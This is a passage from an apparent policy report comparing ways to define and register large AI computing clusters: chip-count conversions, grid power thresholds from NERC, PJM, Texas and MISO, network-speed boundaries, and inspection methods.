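| 8-bit speed, or highest TPP | 8.8 |
| Fastest dense speed of each chip | 17.7 |

A count in H100-equivalents is only as exact as the conversion used to produce it. Epoch AI's database converts chips by their 8-bit speed, and a legal rule that adopted the unit without specifying the method would leave open which numerical precision to use. The agency would also have to add each new chip model to its conversion table and say what applies until it does. For a chip that a company designs for its own data centers, the company may be the agency's only source for the rating.

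The largest sites exceed the order's threshold whichever conversion is used. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which is 29 times the threshold at 8 bits. Even if every chip there slowed as much at 16 bits as a Rubin does, the site would still have more than six times the threshold. The choice of conversion determines whether sites within a few multiples of the threshold exceed it.

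### A threshold of 16 H100s

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower threshold than the 2023 order. It would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This goes well beyond registration, but the treaty still has to define how large a collection of chips must be for the rules to apply. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined peak at 16 bits is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1/6,300 of the threshold in the 2023 order.

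The draft's limits on training help explain the hardware threshold. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Sixteen H100s working at 16-bit precision and 50% utilization would take about 15 days to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A group that stayed under the hardware threshold could therefore still carry out a small run that required approval, but would need years to complete a prohibited one.

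At this level, small differences in conversion decide who is covered. The draft expresses 16 H100-equivalents as 15,824 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 253,184, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. It takes two Rubins to exceed the TPP figure, four to exceed the speed figure at 16 bits, and five to exceed the memory figure. Nvidia puts two Rubins on each module, so one module could exceed the threshold by TPP but fall well below it by memory.

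A university department or a small company could cross such a threshold with one purchase, and spare chips could cross it without being plugged in. The agency couldn't find these sites from outside, because sixteen H100s draw at most about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as one ordinary server rack. Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblowers, among other methods. That effort may be justified for a treaty meant to stop secret AI development, but the small staff of a domestic register would spend most of their time on owners whose machines could not train a large model in any useful period.

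### Records for checking a declaration

Each measure needs evidence that somebody other than the owner can examine.

| Measure | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved performance | Job logs and readings from the chips | The operator controls them |
| Number of accelerators | Purchase orders, invoices, delivery notes, serial-number inventories, a walk through the racks | Chips can move after delivery |
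| Peak OP/s | The same, with manufacturers' datasheets | Chips without a public datasheet |
| TPP | The same, with export-license applications for chips shipped abroad | No license application for domestic sales |
| H100-equivalents | The same, with the agency's conversion table | Models not yet in the table |

To calculate a site's peak speed, TPP or H100-equivalents, an agency mainly needs to verify how many accelerators of each model the site holds, because those counts are not public and the chips' ratings mostly are. A rule would therefore lose little by requiring owners to declare models and numbers and having the agency do the conversion. The agency could then also correct a mistaken rating without asking anyone to file again.

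An outsider without access to purchase records has to estimate chip counts from satellite images and permits, as Epoch AI does. These estimates are good enough to show that Colossus 2 is over any threshold discussed here, but not to distinguish 50,000 H100s from 51,000. Sales records are precise enough for that, but they show only what a company bought and perhaps where the supplier sent it. A company that buys 60,000 H100s may install half of them in another state.

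## Electrical power as the trigger

Unlike chips, which can move to another building after delivery, a large electricity supply stays where it is. It also leaves records with a utility, usually a separate company from the data center's owner. Several US grid authorities now use or propose to use electrical demand to decide which facilities must register or follow special rules. Their main thresholds are 50 and 75 MW. A threshold in megawatts avoids the disputes about numerical precision and sparse ratings, but it raises a dispute over which power figure to use, because one building has several and the threshold may fall between them.

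### Four figures for one building

Suppose a building has space and cooling for 40 MW of IT equipment. Cooling and losses add 30%, which is within the 20% to 50% range that Epoch AI gives. The owner hoped to expand, so its contract with the utility is for 60 MW. Some racks are still empty and the machines are rarely all busy at once, so the meter has never recorded more than 46 MW.

| Measure | What it covers | This building | Reaches 50 MW? |
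|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | Servers, storage and network equipment at full capacity | 40 MW | No |
| Connected load | All equipment, including cooling and losses | 52 MW | Yes |
| Contracted capacity | The most the utility has agreed to supply | 60 MW | Yes |
| Measured peak | The highest demand recorded so far | 46 MW | No |

IT load is the closest of the four to computing capacity because it excludes cooling, which varies with climate and building design. But the utility's meter usually records everything the site draws, so an agency that wants the IT figure has to ask the owner or read meters inside the building.

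Anyone with an equipment list can calculate a site's connected load before it opens, but the rule has to say how to treat standby equipment. Data centers install spare cooling units and duplicate power supplies so that one can fail without stopping the computers. Adding up every rating would therefore overstate the most power the site could draw at once.

Contracted capacity is the earliest power figure available, and it appears in a document that two companies have signed. If the utility enforces the limit, the owner can't exceed it without a new agreement. However, some owners never use all the capacity they reserve.

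Measured peak power is the hardest figure to dispute but the least suitable trigger. It can't be measured until the site is running, and it varies with the weather and the workload, much as achieved performance does. It also depends on the metering interval, since a meter that averages over 15 minutes would smooth out the sudden jumps that training runs cause.

### NERC's first draft

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has the most developed power-based register. NERC writes and enforces standards for the bulk power system, which is the high-voltage network and the power stations that feed it. A federal regulation cited by Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, already requires "each user, owner and operator" of that system to register. NERC's registry criteria determine which companies this covers in practice. Until 2026 the criteria did not cover data centers,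 which regulators had treated mainly as ordinary electricity customers, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity". According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it covered loads of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), with more than 1 MW of IT load. The draft applied the 20 MW threshold at one connection point.

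The IT condition was very weak. A 100 MW steelworks with a 2 MW server room would have met all three tests and been registered as a computational load. But operators would have found it hard to evade the draft by putting AI hardware inside a factory, since even a small amount would have counted.

### FERC's order and the July disturbance

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, made the project compulsory on July 16. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to develop standards for computational loads and the accompanying registry criteria by December 31, 2026, and to file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already set itself the December date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave. The order contains no megawatt figure, so NERC could still choose the threshold.

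NERC had proposed defining "computational load" in its standards as the power demand from IT equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware, and a footnote in the order quotes this definition. Computational load is the same as IT load, but the registration threshold in NERC's later draft uses total connected load. The building in the table above has a computational load of 40 MW and a connected load of 52 MW, so someone who mixed up the two would wrongly conclude that its owner need not register.

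Six days after the order, a fault occurred on a 230 kV line in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility. Protective equipment cleared the fault normally, but nearby data centers reacted by cutting their demand. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) cites figures from PJM, the regional grid operator, showing that total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a loss of 3,779 MW, or nearly 4%. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes, within the thirty that NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability, though voltage and frequency swung widely. NERC's chief executive told industry leaders that it was the largest event of its kind so far.

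The disturbance is good evidence for registering data centers as a class, but weaker evidence for where to set the threshold. Losing that much demand would take 76 sites of 50 MW each or 189 sites of 20 MW each, and the grid would be in the same difficulty either way. Grid operators are concerned with how many sites disconnect together, but a threshold is applied to each site separately.

### The August draft

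NERC published a revised draft on August 19 in response to comments on the first. NERC (2026) replaced the single category with two, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator, and raised the load and voltage thresholds. The revised text, reproduced in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), applies to the owner or operator of a site whose "total connected Load" reaches 50 MW, supplied through equipment connected at 100 kV or more "from one or more points of connection".

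Counting several connection points together mattered more once the threshold rose. A 60 MW site with two 30 MW supply lines would have exceeded the April threshold on either line alone. If NERC had raised the threshold to 50 MW but still assessed each connection point separately, that site would have fallen below the threshold.

The draft defines a site as one or more buildings, structures or installations "at a single location" that primarily contain IT infrastructure. Qualifying uses are AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining, the delivery of software, and other data-center computing. The steelworks with a server room is no longer covered. But the draft sets no numerical threshold for "primarily", which could be measured by power, floor area or value. A plant with 60 MW of industrial furnaces and 40 MW of accelerators is mainly a factory by power, but might be mainly a data center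 by equipment value.

Under the definition's location phrase, neighboring buildings probably count as one site, although the definition gives no distance. Meier's (2026) summary in *NERC Computational Load Update* leaves the phrase out, and without it a company's buildings in different cities could also be read as one site.

The voltage condition makes sense for a body that looks after the high-voltage network, but it is unrelated to computing. A 55 MW data center on a 69 kV line would have had to register under the April draft but apparently not under the August one, whatever chips it contained. The condition also leaves some doubt about how far upstream to look. If a building takes its supply at 35 kV from a substation connected at 138 kV, its owner and NERC could disagree about whether the building is "supplied through" the higher-voltage equipment.

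Separate registrations for owners and operators help when one company owns the site and another runs it, but they don't guarantee that NERC learns who uses the chips. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to register only if using Oracle's chips counted as operating the site, which is an unlikely reading.

### Why 50 MW

NERC's case for the new threshold relies on an estimate of how much demand it covers, which Brinckman of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy sets out. Active data centers account for 41,827 MW, and new ones should add 37,675 MW by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. The criteria of 50 MW and 100 kV capture 68,228 MW of this, or 86%. Raising the power threshold to 75 MW would reduce the captured load to 63,960 MW, or 80%.

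Raising the threshold from 50 MW to 75 MW would therefore exclude another 4,268 MW from the register. If all of that belongs to sites between 50 and 75 MW, it represents between 57 and 85 sites. That seems a modest number of additional registrations to cover another five percentage points of national data-center demand, and it supports 50 MW over 75 MW reasonably well.

The comparison doesn't include the 20 MW threshold that NERC proposed in April, so readers can't tell how much coverage NERC gave up in August or how many small owners it spared. Data centers expected by the end of 2027 make up 47% of the base, and developers may cancel or delay some of them. The figures come from companies' answers to NERC's alerts and from a commercial dataset by Aterio, an energy-data provider. Brinckman doesn't say whether the megawatts are connected load, contracted capacity or something else.

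The 14% left out, or 11,274 MW, deserves more attention in AI oversight than it gets in discussions of grid reliability. Most of it probably serves ordinary computing, but if a tenth served AI and total power were 1.35 times IT power, the unregistered sites would hold about 835 MW of AI equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, spread over many sites that are each fairly small or connected at lower voltage.

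### The ballot and the filing

Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the associated reliability standards had passed their final ballot and gone to NERC's board by October 15. The ballot covered the standards that registered companies would have to follow. The registry criteria are part of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which went out for comment separately. The thresholds did not change over the autumn. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, still gives them as 50 MW and 100 kV, with approval by the board and federal regulators still pending.

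NERC then submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, December 2, 2026). Brinckman's August timetable puts FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027. Until FERC approves the criteria, data-center owners have no duty to register under the proposed 50 MW threshold.

### PJM, Texas and MISO

PJM, which runs the largest US grid and covers 13 states, has proposed a register of its own. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a filing of November 16 that defines a large load as 50 MW or more at a single location. The register would record how much service each large load has now, and PJM would study any request for new or increased service against that baseline. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, and for the new services and related changes to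 take effect on March 16, 2027.

Only the Texas threshold is already in force. State regulators approved a 75 MW threshold for large loads in May 2025, and the legislature wrote it into law the following month through Senate Bill 6. Brinckman's comparison shows no voltage condition and no distinction between data centers and other industrial users, so an 80 MW chemical plant is also above the threshold.

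The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid across much of the central United States. According to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026), it would classify loads above 50 MW as large, and large loads with at least 25 MW of demand from IT equipment as computational. The 25 MW threshold gives engineers a number to check, where NERC's definition uses the word "primarily". It would also cover the plant with 60 MW of furnaces and 40 MW of accelerators.

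| Rule | Status | Power | Voltage | Type of facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 | Replaced | 20 MW | 60 kV | More than 1 MW of IT load |
| NERC, August 2026 | Awaiting FERC | 50 MW connected load | 100 kV | Primarily IT infrastructure |
| PJM | Awaiting FERC | 50 MW at a single location | None reported | Any large load |
| Texas | In force | 75 MW | None | Any large load |
| MISO | Proposed | Above 50 MW | None reported | At least 25 MW of IT demand for computational loads |

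These are three of the many regional schemes under way. Six grid operators filed large-load rules after FERC questioned their existing rules in June. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the operators use similar tools, including size thresholds, but have not converged on a national approach. A company with identical data centers in two regions could have different duties for each.

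On the example campus, each building has 30 MW of IT load, or 36 to 45 MW of connected load once cooling and losses are added. Every building, including the fifth one 10 km away, would have exceeded NERC's April threshold alone if its supply met the voltage condition. No building reaches 50 MW alone, so the fifth never crosses the threshold in the August draft, PJM and MISO. If the four neighboring buildings count as a single location, they cross it when the second one opens, with a combined 72 to 90 MW. In Texas, whether the second building takes the campus past 75 MW depends on how efficient the cooling is. A campus with low overheads would cross that threshold six months later, when the third building opens.

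### Computing capacity per megawatt

To compare these thresholds with the 10²⁰ operations per second in the 2023 order, a drafter needs to know how much computing a megawatt supports. The conversion is:

C = (P ÷ k) × h × 1.979 × 10¹⁵

Here C is peak operations per second at 8-bit precision, P is the connected load in megawatts, k is the ratio of total power to IT power, and h is the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load. The last figure in the formula is the 8-bit speed of one H100.

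Epoch AI's site data from July 2026 imply that h is about 790 to 1,240 at large US sites and about 480 at a Huawei site. The next table shows how much power each site would need to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 H100-equivalents, if k is between 1.2 and 1.5.

| Site | H100-equivalents per MW of IT load | IT load needed | Connected load needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1,240 | 41 MW | 49–61 MW |
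| Google Omaha | 840 | 60 MW | 72–90 MW |
| Lowest of the large US sites | 790 | 64 MW | 77–96 MW |
| Huawei | 480 | 105 MW | 126–158 MW |

A common rule of thumb would equate 50 MW with 10²⁰ operations per second, which is right for 50 MW of IT load at about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. However, NERC's threshold applies to connected load, and 50 MW of connected load leaves only 33 to 42 MW for the computers. At the US ratios, that supports 5.2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.02 × 10²⁰ operations per second. NERC's line is therefore usually somewhat stricter than the order's was, and the Texas line is close to it for a site like Google Omaha.

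These figures are for 8-bit precision. At 16 bits, a site full of H100s would need twice as much power.

The ratios are estimates. Where Epoch AI infers the number of chips from a site's power, the ratio partly reflects Epoch's assumption about the hardware. The gap between Huawei and the US sites is too wide to dismiss on those grounds, and is probably because Huawei's chips are less efficient. The gap would matter in an international agreement because, under a single limit of 50 MW of IT load, a country with Huawei's hardware could run about 24,000 H100-equivalents at an unregistered site, while a country with Abilene's could run 62,000.

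### Advantages of a power trigger

The main advantage of power as a trigger is that the evidence comes from someone other than the registrant. A company that wants 50 MW must apply to a utility, which then has to plan lines, transformers and a substation. The utility needs an accurate number for its own purposes, because it bills for the electricity and has to keep the network stable. A chip inventory, by contrast, usually comes from the registrant, which would rather not register, and suppliers' records provide only a partial check.

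Applications also come early. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports that the study process for large connections in PJM's territory takes two years, which PJM hopes to cut to one. Even with a one-year process, an agency could learn of a planned site long before the owner installs any accelerators, and perhaps before the owner decides which ones to buy. However, PJM's filing lists speculative requests as one reason for reform, so a register built from applications would include sites that developers never finish.

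A power threshold has an advantage over one based on chip ratings when a chip is secret or new. An accelerator without a public datasheet still draws electricity, so a threshold in megawatts applies to it from the first day, without anyone having to add the chip to a conversion table.

A large load is also hard to conceal. Transmission lines and rows of cooling units show up in satellite images, and the July disturbance was visible in PJM's demand within moments. Concealment would be easiest next to another large user. A 30 MW hall of accelerators beside a 300 MW aluminum smelter could share its connection, and the utility might notice only a 10% increase in a bill that already varies. The hall would meet MISO's 25 MW test for IT demand, if someone reported it, but might fall outside NERC's August definition because the combined site is primarily a smelter.

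### Where power misleads

A register based on power alone contains many facilities that no AI regulator needs. NERC deliberately includes cryptocurrency mines because they can disconnect as suddenly as AI data centers, but Bitcoin mining chips do only one calculation and can't train a language model. Texas and PJM also include factories. These extra entries are a minor problem, because an agency can remove them by asking one question about what the equipment is. Some are worth keeping. A mine's owner could replace its machines with accelerators without changing the grid connection, and the register would already include the site.

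The larger problem is the facilities that a megawatt threshold misses. Efficient sites are the most likely to stay below the threshold, and they can do the most computing per megawatt. For example, two data centers that each have 40 MW of identical IT equipment can do the same work. If cooling and losses add 20% at one and 30% at the other, their connected loads are 48 MW and 52 MW, and only the second must register under a 50 MW threshold. Better chips have the same effect on a larger scale, so a fixed threshold covers less of the computing that matters as hardware improves.

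On-site generation complicates the measurement further. A data center with 100 MW of connected load and gas turbines supplying 60 MW takes 40 MW from the grid. It is above the threshold if the rule counts everything the equipment draws (gross demand) and below it if the rule subtracts the site's own generation. PJM's rules restrict this kind of subtraction with a 50 MW threshold. In June 2026, FERC exempted certain plants that produce heat and power together, provided that the load stops when the generator does, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The exemption is reasonable for a factory that can't run without steam from its own plant, since it would never suddenly need the grid. A rule about computing should count gross demand, because the source of the electricity is irrelevant to its purpose.

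NERC's definition also requires a connection to the bulk power system, so gross demand alone doesn't determine whether a data center belongs on the register. A data center that generated all its own power and had no grid connection would be excluded even at 500 MW. NERC has no reason to track such a site, because it can't disturb the grid. An AI regulator that relied on NERC's register would miss the site and would have to find it another way, for instance through permits for its turbines.

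Most of these faults are easier to correct if power is only the first of two tests. An agency could use a megawatt threshold to decide which owners must answer a short inquiry, then use chip models and counts to decide which of them belong on an AI register. Reports required under NERC's draft standards would already contain some of the information the inquiry needs. According to Meier's summary, owners would report the amount or percentage of IT equipment and its expected uses, with updates at least every 13 months. Those reports would go to grid planners, so an AI agency would need a legal right to see them.

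The first threshold would have to be low enough to cover the efficient sites. At Abilene's ratio and with 20% overhead, a site needs a connected load of 49 MW to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. NERC's 50 MW threshold would therefore cover nearly every grid-connected site of that capacity whose hardware is no more efficient than Abilene's. A 75 MW threshold would miss sites capable of up to 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

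## Network connections as the boundary of a cluster

Four 30 MW buildings can draw the same power whether their machines work on one job or serve four unrelated customers. A power reading therefore can't show whether the buildings hold one cluster or several. The US computing-cluster definition used network speed to set the boundary. The threshold was 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 order and 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 proposal, and the proposal had no other boundary.

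### From machines to clusters

An owner can apply the definition's words "transitively connected" as a procedure:

1. Draw a point for every machine.
2. Draw a line between two points wherever their connection exceeds the threshold, and ignore slower connections.
3. Start at any point and follow the lines. Every machine within reach belongs to the same cluster.
4. Repeat from a machine outside that cluster until every machine belongs to one.
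5. Add up the peak operations per second in each cluster and compare each total with 10²⁰.

Suppose a building has six halls, A to F, each treated as one machine. Each hall has about 10,000 H100s, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Links of 400 Gbit/s join A to B, B to C, D to E and E to F, and a 200 Gbit/s link joins C to D. With a link threshold of 300 Gbit/s, the procedure finds two clusters, ABC and DEF. Each has a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the owner has nothing to register. If the owner then upgrades the link between C and D to 400 Gbit/s, the clusters merge into one with a capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is above the registration threshold, although the building has no more accelerators than before. With the order's figure of 100 Gbit/s, the halls would have formed a single cluster even before the upgrade.

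### The networks in an AI data center

Links within a rack are the fastest. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, accelerators connect directly to each other over a network called NVLink. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each accelerator over NVLink and 0.45 terabytes per second for each accelerator's connection to other racks. Both figures add the two directions. Converted to bits, the speeds in one direction are 12 and 1.8 terabits per second.

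| Network | Example | Speed in Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | Vera Rubin, NVLink | 12,000 per accelerator |
| Between racks | Vera Rubin, network cards | 1,800 per accelerator |
| Between racks | NVIDIA Quantum-X800 switch | 800 per port |
| Between data centers and regions | Meta's Prometheus | 16 to 48 million per pair of regions |

The switch figure comes from NVIDIA's product page, and the regional figure comes from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). For long-distance lines, ZenML's *Scaling Network Infrastructure to Support AI Workload Growth at Hyperscale*, a secondhand summary, describes 400 and 800 Gbit/s optical equipment on Meta's backbone, the network that connects its sites.

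These categories don't always match the physical layout. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a data center in which one NVLink group of 72 accelerators occupies two racks. The site resembles the example campus, with five buildings of about 30 MW each. Its operator gave each accelerator an 800 Gbit/s connection to the rest of the network, twice the speed in the reference design, because it expected the site to become part of a 1,000 MW cluster.

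A network test matters most for links between buildings. According to Converge Digest, Meta emptied five adjacent data centers, dug trenches for new fiber and quadrupled the network capacity to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. The cluster's peak is 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision. If Meta spread the chips evenly, each building has 5.1 × 10¹⁹, about half the order's threshold. A rule that applied the threshold to each building separately would then have missed what Converge Digest calls the largest AI cluster in the world at its launch.

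### What counts as 300 Gbit/s

Neither version of the US definition specifies whether the speed refers to one port, one machine or all the links between two groups. OpenAI splits each 800 Gbit/s network interface into eight links of 100 Gbit/s and runs each link to a different switch, which creates eight parallel networks. This design keeps a training run going when links or switches fail, and it needs fewer layers of switches. A diagram in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* shows two layers joining 131,072 network cards, while a conventional network with three layers joins 65,536.

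If the rule measures each link separately, no link between those cards exceeds 100 Gbit/s. The procedure would break the cluster into single machines or racks, and the owner would have nothing to register. If the rule adds up the speeds of the links from each interface, the total is 800 Gbit/s and the whole network is one cluster. OpenAI had good engineering reasons for this design, so a rule that measures single links could miss very large clusters even if nobody tries to evade the rule.

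Adding up links per machine requires a definition of "machine". *Meta's H100 clusters* (Lockwood) describes older Meta servers in which eight accelerators share eight 400 Gbit/s cards for traffic with other accelerators, or 3,200 Gbit/s in total. A Vera Rubin "machine" could be one accelerator, a module of two or a rack of 72, with one-way speeds of 1,800, 3,600 and 129,600 Gbit/s respectively. Measuring the speed per accelerator avoids this problem.

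A rule should also state the unit of network speed and whether it counts one direction or both. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives the speed of a network card as 1.6 TB/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 Tb/s. The first figure is in terabytes and the second in terabits, so they differ by a factor of eight. Counting both directions instead of one doubles a figure.

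Owners can also change the speed of installed equipment. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card can run at 800, 400, 200 or 100 Gbit/s. An owner who set every card to 200 Gbit/s would fall below the 300 Gbit/s threshold and could raise the speed later if the cables and switches allowed it. Using the rated speed of the slowest component on each path would prevent this, and would be consistent with measuring peak rather than achieved computing capacity.

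The most awkward question is which equipment can count as linking two machines. Accelerators in different racks usually communicate through switches, so the procedure has to follow connections through switches. But it could also follow them through shared storage. Each Meta server in Lockwood's description has two more 400 Gbit/s cards for its front-end network, which handles traffic such as loading data. If two separate training clusters read from the same storage over such cards, they become one cluster under either US threshold.

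Without the single-data-center condition, the procedure could follow a company's backbone until it counted all the company's sites as one cluster, and then continue into another company's network if a fast enough link connected the two. The proposal doesn't define "data center networking", so that phrase might not prevent this. A better rule would follow only the back-end network, which carries traffic between accelerators during a job, and any other network an operator uses for the same purpose.

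### What the two speed thresholds select now

Common port speeds double at each step, so "over 100" means at least 200 Gbit/s for a single port, and "over 300" means at least 400. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) notes that research institutions with internal networks of 1 or 10 Gbit/s struggle to move terabytes of data a day. It also describes Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas whose 100 Gbit/s links to its computing nodes would meet the order's threshold if it were "at least 100" instead of "over 100".

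New AI network equipment is much faster than both thresholds. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes switches with 64 ports and a total of 51.2 Tbit/s, or 800 Gbit/s per port. A company that buys enough accelerators to reach 10²⁰ operations per second will probably buy a network to match, so either speed threshold now excludes few new clusters, apart from those with split or slowed ports. Raising the threshold would do little good, since it would exclude older clusters that can still train large models. The network condition is still useful for deciding which machines count as one cluster.

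### Bandwidth across the narrowest cut

The procedure merges two groups over a single fast link, even if that link is far too small for the machines on either side. Engineers have a measure that takes the size of the groups into account. Divide the machines into two equal halves, add up the speeds of all the links between the halves, and repeat for every possible division. The lowest total is the bandwidth across the network's narrowest cut, or bisection bandwidth:

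B = min over equal halves (sum of the speeds of links between the halves)

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes this as the dominant factor in how well training scales across machines. In ordinary training, accelerators repeatedly combine their results, so data has to cross every division of the network, and the narrowest one delays the rest.

After the upgrade in the six-hall example, the narrowest cut separates ABC from DEF and has a bandwidth of 400 Gbit/s. Each side has 30,000 accelerators, so each accelerator's share is about 0.013 Gbit/s. In the Meta cluster that Lockwood describes, about 24,600 accelerators form eight blocks, and the links between blocks carry one-seventh of what the machines could send. That leaves about 57 Gbit/s per accelerator, over 4,000 times the share in the six-hall example. The US procedure treats each network as a single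 cluster, but only Meta's was built for training across the whole network.

A threshold of 10 Gbit/s per accelerator would separate these two cases, while 100 Gbit/s would split Meta's cluster into its eight blocks. *High Throughput Data Center Topology Design* (2013) suggests a way to choose the figure. It models two groups of machines and varies the capacity of the links between them. As capacity falls, throughput stays at its peak over a wide range and then drops. This happens because, with random traffic between equal groups, about half the messages cross from one group to the other, but each needs only one hop to cross. If a message takes D hops on average, at least 1/(2D) of all traffic must use the links between the groups, or an eighth if D is four. AI training doesn't produce random traffic, so a law shouldn't adopt that fraction, but engineers could look for the same drop in real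 training jobs. Training methods that exchange results only occasionally would lower the figure.

Calculating the narrowest cut requires a map of the network and the speed of every link. In 2006, US officials considered adding interconnect bandwidth to their formula for computer exports. According to the Federal Register, the alternatives they reviewed "raised definitional problems" or required more of the vendors' proprietary data. The objection about proprietary data is weaker for a register, because the owner already has the network map. An agency could also simplify the test by examining only the cuts at building walls. It would add up the capacity of the fiber leaving each building and divide the total by the number of accelerators inside.

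### Delay and physical volume

A rule could instead limit the communication delay between machines. Meta's network for joining neighboring data centers has strict limits on distance and delay, according to Techstrong IT. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber, so a signal from the example campus takes at least 50 microseconds to reach the fifth building, 10 km away. An owner can't reduce that minimum without shortening the cable, but can easily add delay, for instance by using a longer cable. A delay limit therefore works much like a distance limit, which would be simpler to write and check.

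US export controls set the boundary of a supercomputer by physical volume. As of August 2026, BIS's regulations (15 CFR 772.1) define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The volume equals 6,400 square feet of floor under racks 6.5 feet high, enough for 400 racks of the size BIS gives as an example. It can include the empty space between racks and can extend across adjacent floors of a building.

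The definition sets no network speed. A note mentions networking as typical of supercomputers, and BIS defines a "system" as items that "operate together to perform a function", so unrelated servers in one room shouldn't qualify. An inspector can check the volume with a tape measure and the performance with a chip inventory. However, the definition covers dense computers rather than large ones. At NVIDIA's ratings, 22 Vera Rubin racks reach 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision. Their 1,584 accelerators have an 8-bit peak of 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just over a quarter of the order's threshold. A much larger cluster of older chips could fall outside the definition if its owner left enough space between racks. The five buildings in Meta's cluster also can't be counted together, because they wouldn't fit in the volume.

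### Using and checking a network test

Each arrangement of the example campus produces a different result under a network test but the same result under a property-line test, which does not depend on how the machines are connected.

| Fast network | Clusters | Peak OP/s of each at 8 bits | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in each building | 4 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Each tenant joins two of the four buildings | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
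| Joins all four buildings | 1 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Also joins the fifth building | 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

When two tenants share a site, the network test also shows which machines each company can use together, while counting by property line combines both companies' machines into one total. The network is therefore the better boundary for AI oversight, provided that the agency can check it. Epoch AI instead groups buildings that are close together and have the same owner or operator, whether or not they share a network. That suits a database built partly from satellite images, which can't show buried fiber connections between buildings.

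An inspector inside the site has more evidence. NVIDIA supplies software that monitors an entire Quantum-X800 network, and an agency could ask for the software's list of links and compare a sample with the actual cables. Purchase records for switches and optical equipment provide another check. But the operator runs the software and could leave part of the network off the list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a verifier who doesn't know which devices belong to a cluster may receive selective reports. One of its remedies is to fix accelerators into groups that have fast internal links but severely limited links to anything outside the group.

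*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes network equipment with a physical switch that allows either about 1 Mbit/s or the normal 400 Gbit/s, so an inspector can see which setting is in use. Operators could still bypass the switch with another cable, so the scheme also needs random inspections, security cameras and checks on cable suppliers.

Monitoring devices could record network traffic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors could fit them to network cards and switches, but fitting them to connections between individual chips would be very difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing one on the data center's link to the outside world. That device could reveal traffic with a distant site, but it would miss any traffic carried over an undeclared second fiber.

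Such measures may suit a treaty between rivals, but they are excessive for a domestic register. They also show the test's main weakness, that an operator can change a network connection in minutes, whereas a new electricity supply takes years. Under a practical rule, the agency would presume that neighboring buildings with fiber between them form one cluster unless the operator proved, with network diagrams and a site visit, that the machines are separate. The agency would then have to find only the fiber, because the burden of proof would fall on the operator, who already has the diagrams.

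## Training one model across several sites

Ordinary training needs a fast connection between the machines working on a job, and a network test relies on this. But researchers have developed training methods that work over much slower connections. If a rule assesses each site separately, a developer who can train one large model across several smaller sites may never have to register any of them.

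### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. In data parallelism, the usual way to divide this work, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update before starting the next step.

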